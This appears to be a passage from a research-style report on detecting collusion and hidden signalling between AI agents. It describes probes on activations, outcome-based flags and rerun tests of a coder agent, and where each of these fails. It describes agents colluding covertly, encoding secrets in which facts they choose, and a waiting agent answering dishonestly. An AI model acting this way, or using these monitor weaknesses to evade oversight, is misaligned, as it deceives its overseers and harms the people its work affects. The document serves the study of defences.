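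*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced a probe that reads agents' activations and separates colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman later found that it failed to separate colluders from agents that were told to collude but refused, with an AUROC of 0.46. The probe was detecting the instruction to collude, which only the colluders had received in the original tests. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the negative cases. It reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' context.

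If the company tests for covert influence by comparing a contractor who received the coder's report with one who received nothing, any useful fact in the report could explain a difference in their behaviour. The control contractor should receive the same open information without the secret, which is hard to arrange when the secret may lie in the choice of facts.

### Effects that appear too late

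The clearest behavioural evidence often comes after the damage. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, a simple rule that flagged any vote for the unfair option identified successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. Reading the discussion would not have helped much either, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the unfair option by then.

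The rule was less useful in a second task, where agents reviewed software changes. Honest reviewers sometimes approved flawed code too, and at a 1% false alarm rate the rule caught only 15% of attempts.

An early warning of collusion has to rely on something other than the outcome. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same collusive instruction, let them choose whether to follow it, and trained a probe to distinguish those that did from those that didn't. Before the vote, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. It is far from reliable and requires access to the agents' activations.

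Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for their method. The message must have immediate effects, and the tester must be able to intercept and replay it and to observe the receiver's response without letting it do real harm. These conditions suit a model that reads its own reasoning and then answers a question. They fit the sale badly, because the contractor might keep the information for months before using it. If the company had a copy of the contractor's agent, it could ask that copy about the sale at once, but an agent that intends to wait has a strong reason not to answer honestly.

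### When the receiver is out of reach

The contractor may well be a person or an agent that another company runs. The software company can't replay a report to someone who has already read it, and may never learn what the contractor did next.

If the monitor controls the coder, it can instead test the coder by running it many times with a memo that announces a sale and many times with one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same. If the reports differ systematically between the two sets of runs, they depend on the secret. This works even if the coder and the contractor share a random bit, provided that the bit stays fixed in the coder's context, because changing the memo would then change the phrasing of the report.

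The number of runs needed depends on the signal. If the coder uses phrasing A in 60% of its reports after one memo and 40% after the other, about 100 runs with each memo would give the company an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But the company would have to think of counting phrasing A, and checking thousands of possible features would require many more runs to avoid false alarms. It would also have to check every output, since the signal might be in a tool call or a delay instead of the report.

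An honest coder might fail this test too, because the memo could affect its output even if the coder didn't intend to signal anything, as the PINs did in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments. With enough runs, the company would probably find some difference between the two sets of reports. That difference would be a reason to keep the memo out of the coder's context, but it would not show that the coder was colluding.

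If another company runs the coder as well, the software company can't rerun either side. It can still withhold or alter messages that pass through its own systems. Otherwise it can only watch, and Ghanem's limit applies.
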